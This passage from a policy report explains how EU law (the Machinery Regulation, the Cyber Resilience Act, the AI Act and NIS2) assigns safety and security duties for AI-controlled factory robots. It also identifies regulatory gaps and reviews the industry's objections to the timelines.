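ISO 10218 is also voluntary, but it can gain legal weight in the EU if the Commission formally lists it as a harmonised standard. Regulators then presume that a maker who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. In April 2026, the Commission had nearly finished reviewing around 670 machinery standards for this purpose, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of its machinery expert group. It planned to add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements such as AI safety, so a robot maker may be able to use a standard to show that a fence is strong enough but not that an AI model behaves safely.

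The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Joint assessment of security and physical safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI in OT, December 2025 | Voluntary | Partly: AI failures go into both safety and security plans |
| Zero-trust guidance for OT, April 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, for owners who follow it |
| Guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Voluntary, written for office IT | No |
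| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Yes, by the maker |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Partly: the security assessment includes users' health and safety |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly: covers attacks and faults in the AI system |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU and other participating countries | Partly: unsafe driving counts as an effect of an attack |
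| ISO 10218 (2025) | Voluntary | Yes, where an attack could create a hazard |

### Who is responsible for a factory robot?

Suppose a company sells a robot arm in the EU in March 2027. A learned model uses camera images to choose the arm's movements. A conventional safety controller limits the arm's speed and stops it when a laser scanner detects a person. An integrator installs the arm in a cell, where it loads metal parts into a press. A car-parts factory with 300 employees runs the cell.

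Under EU law, a bare robot arm is usually "partly completed machinery" because it has no specific application until someone fits a tool and installs it in a workspace. The integrator who assembles the robot cell then counts as the manufacturer of the finished machine.

| Party | Main duties | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the arm | Identify which safety requirements the arm meets, including protection against corruption, and explain how to install it safely | Machinery Regulation |
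| | Report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Cyber Resilience Act |
| | For arms sold from 11 December 2027, design for security and supply updates | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Integrator | Assess the whole cell, including attacks through its connections, and attach the CE mark that declares it compliant | Machinery Regulation |
| | If it sells the cell under its own name, take on a maker's security duties and check the components it buys | Cyber Resilience Act |
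| Factory | Assess the risks to workers, train them and maintain the equipment | National workplace safety law |
| | Manage the security of its networks and report significant incidents | National laws under the EU's NIS2 directive |

NIS2 applies to the factory because it makes vehicle parts and has at least 50 employees. A joinery of the same size with the same robot might fall outside the directive, although its workers would face the same danger.

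The Cyber Resilience Act's design and update duties also depend on the sale date. A robot arm sold in January 2028 must meet them, but an identical arm sold in March 2027 is exempt for its whole life unless someone substantially modifies it after the December 2027 deadline.

The factory may also take on the maker's duties unintentionally. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer for the part they changed, or for the whole machine if the change affects its overall safety. A software change can count if the maker did not plan for it and it creates a danger that requires new guards and changes to the safety controls. Suppose the factory retrains the model on its own data and the arm begins to swing parts over a walkway. If the cell then needs another light barrier wired into its safety controller, the factory probably has to assess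 and certify the change itself.

An injured worker can separately claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In deciding whether a robot was defective, a court must consider the security requirements relevant to safety. If a hacker exploited a defect, the maker can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker. Makers therefore have a financial reason to combine their safety and security assessments, even where no law specifies how.

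### Gaps

The example robot's learned model may receive the least legal scrutiny of any of its parts. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to check machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform a safety function. In the example, the conventional controller performs the safety functions, so the maker can argue that the model needs no outside check and that its software isn't critical for safety. People may also dispute whether a model that stops learning before it leaves the maker counts as "self-evolving".

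That argument is sound if the safety controller can stop everything the model might do, but in the example cell it may not be able to. The scanner protects people outside the fence, but a hijacked model could throw a metal part over the fence at a permitted speed. The integrator would find this danger only by assuming that the model is compromised, as in step 5 of the procedure for a team. The law requires a risk assessment that covers foreseeable attacks, but it does not require the integrator to make that assumption.

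The factory's safety officer assesses the press and the arm under workplace law, and its IT department assesses the network under NIS2, but no law explicitly requires the factory to combine the two assessments. Both could do their jobs competently and still miss that a remote-maintenance connection lets an outsider change the arm's speed limit. The Omnibus may leave this gap open. It lists the AI Act provisions that the Commission is to carry over into the Machinery Regulation. The list covers makers' duties, such as quality management, logs and incident reports, but omits the article on companies that use high-risk AI, whose duties include monitoring the system and assigning trained people to oversee it.

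From January 2027 until the Commission's new requirements apply, by August 2028, robot makers will have general duties to prevent corruption but no binding list of attacks on models to defend against. In the meantime, regulators will presume that makers comply if they follow standards written for the AI Act, once those standards exist.

### Industry's objections

In January 2026, a group of industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's security requirements to December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) from CECIMO, which represents machine-tool makers, argues that the requirements are unclear, that the relevant standards were not expected until late 2026, and that makers would face two rounds of compliance within a year. A longer paper, CECIMO's *Joint industry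 Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), adds that security specialists are scarce and that small firms need time to recruit or train them.

The complaint about standards is fair, since IBF Solutions reports that the delays affect prEN 50742, the planned standard on protection against corruption. Without it, a maker has to decide for itself how much protection is adequate and defend that decision later. But the law does not depend on the standard. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that makers have to assess risks in the meantime using current technical standards, and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

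The Machinery Regulation dates from June 2023, which gave makers three and a half years to prepare. An eleven-month delay would also let them sell more machines without the required protection, and those machines could stay in use for 15 years. The Omnibus amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not grant the delay, and in August EUROGIP still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

The industry had more success with its objection to the AI Act. Hartmut Rauen of the VDMA, the German machine builders' association, called the Omnibus the last chance to avoid burdensome double regulation of AI in machinery, according to PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. EU lawmakers maintained that the AI Act complements product safety law without duplicating it, but they conceded that for machinery the two "might lead to overlaps" and moved the AI requirements into the Machinery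 Regulation.

This should spare makers a second conformity assessment for the same robot. The requirements still overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act, since both laws require protection against software tampering. One set of tests could cover both if the standards match. Where the standards conflict, for example over how quickly a maker must install a security patch that changes certified safety software, the maker will need both its safety and its security engineers to help resolve the conflict.
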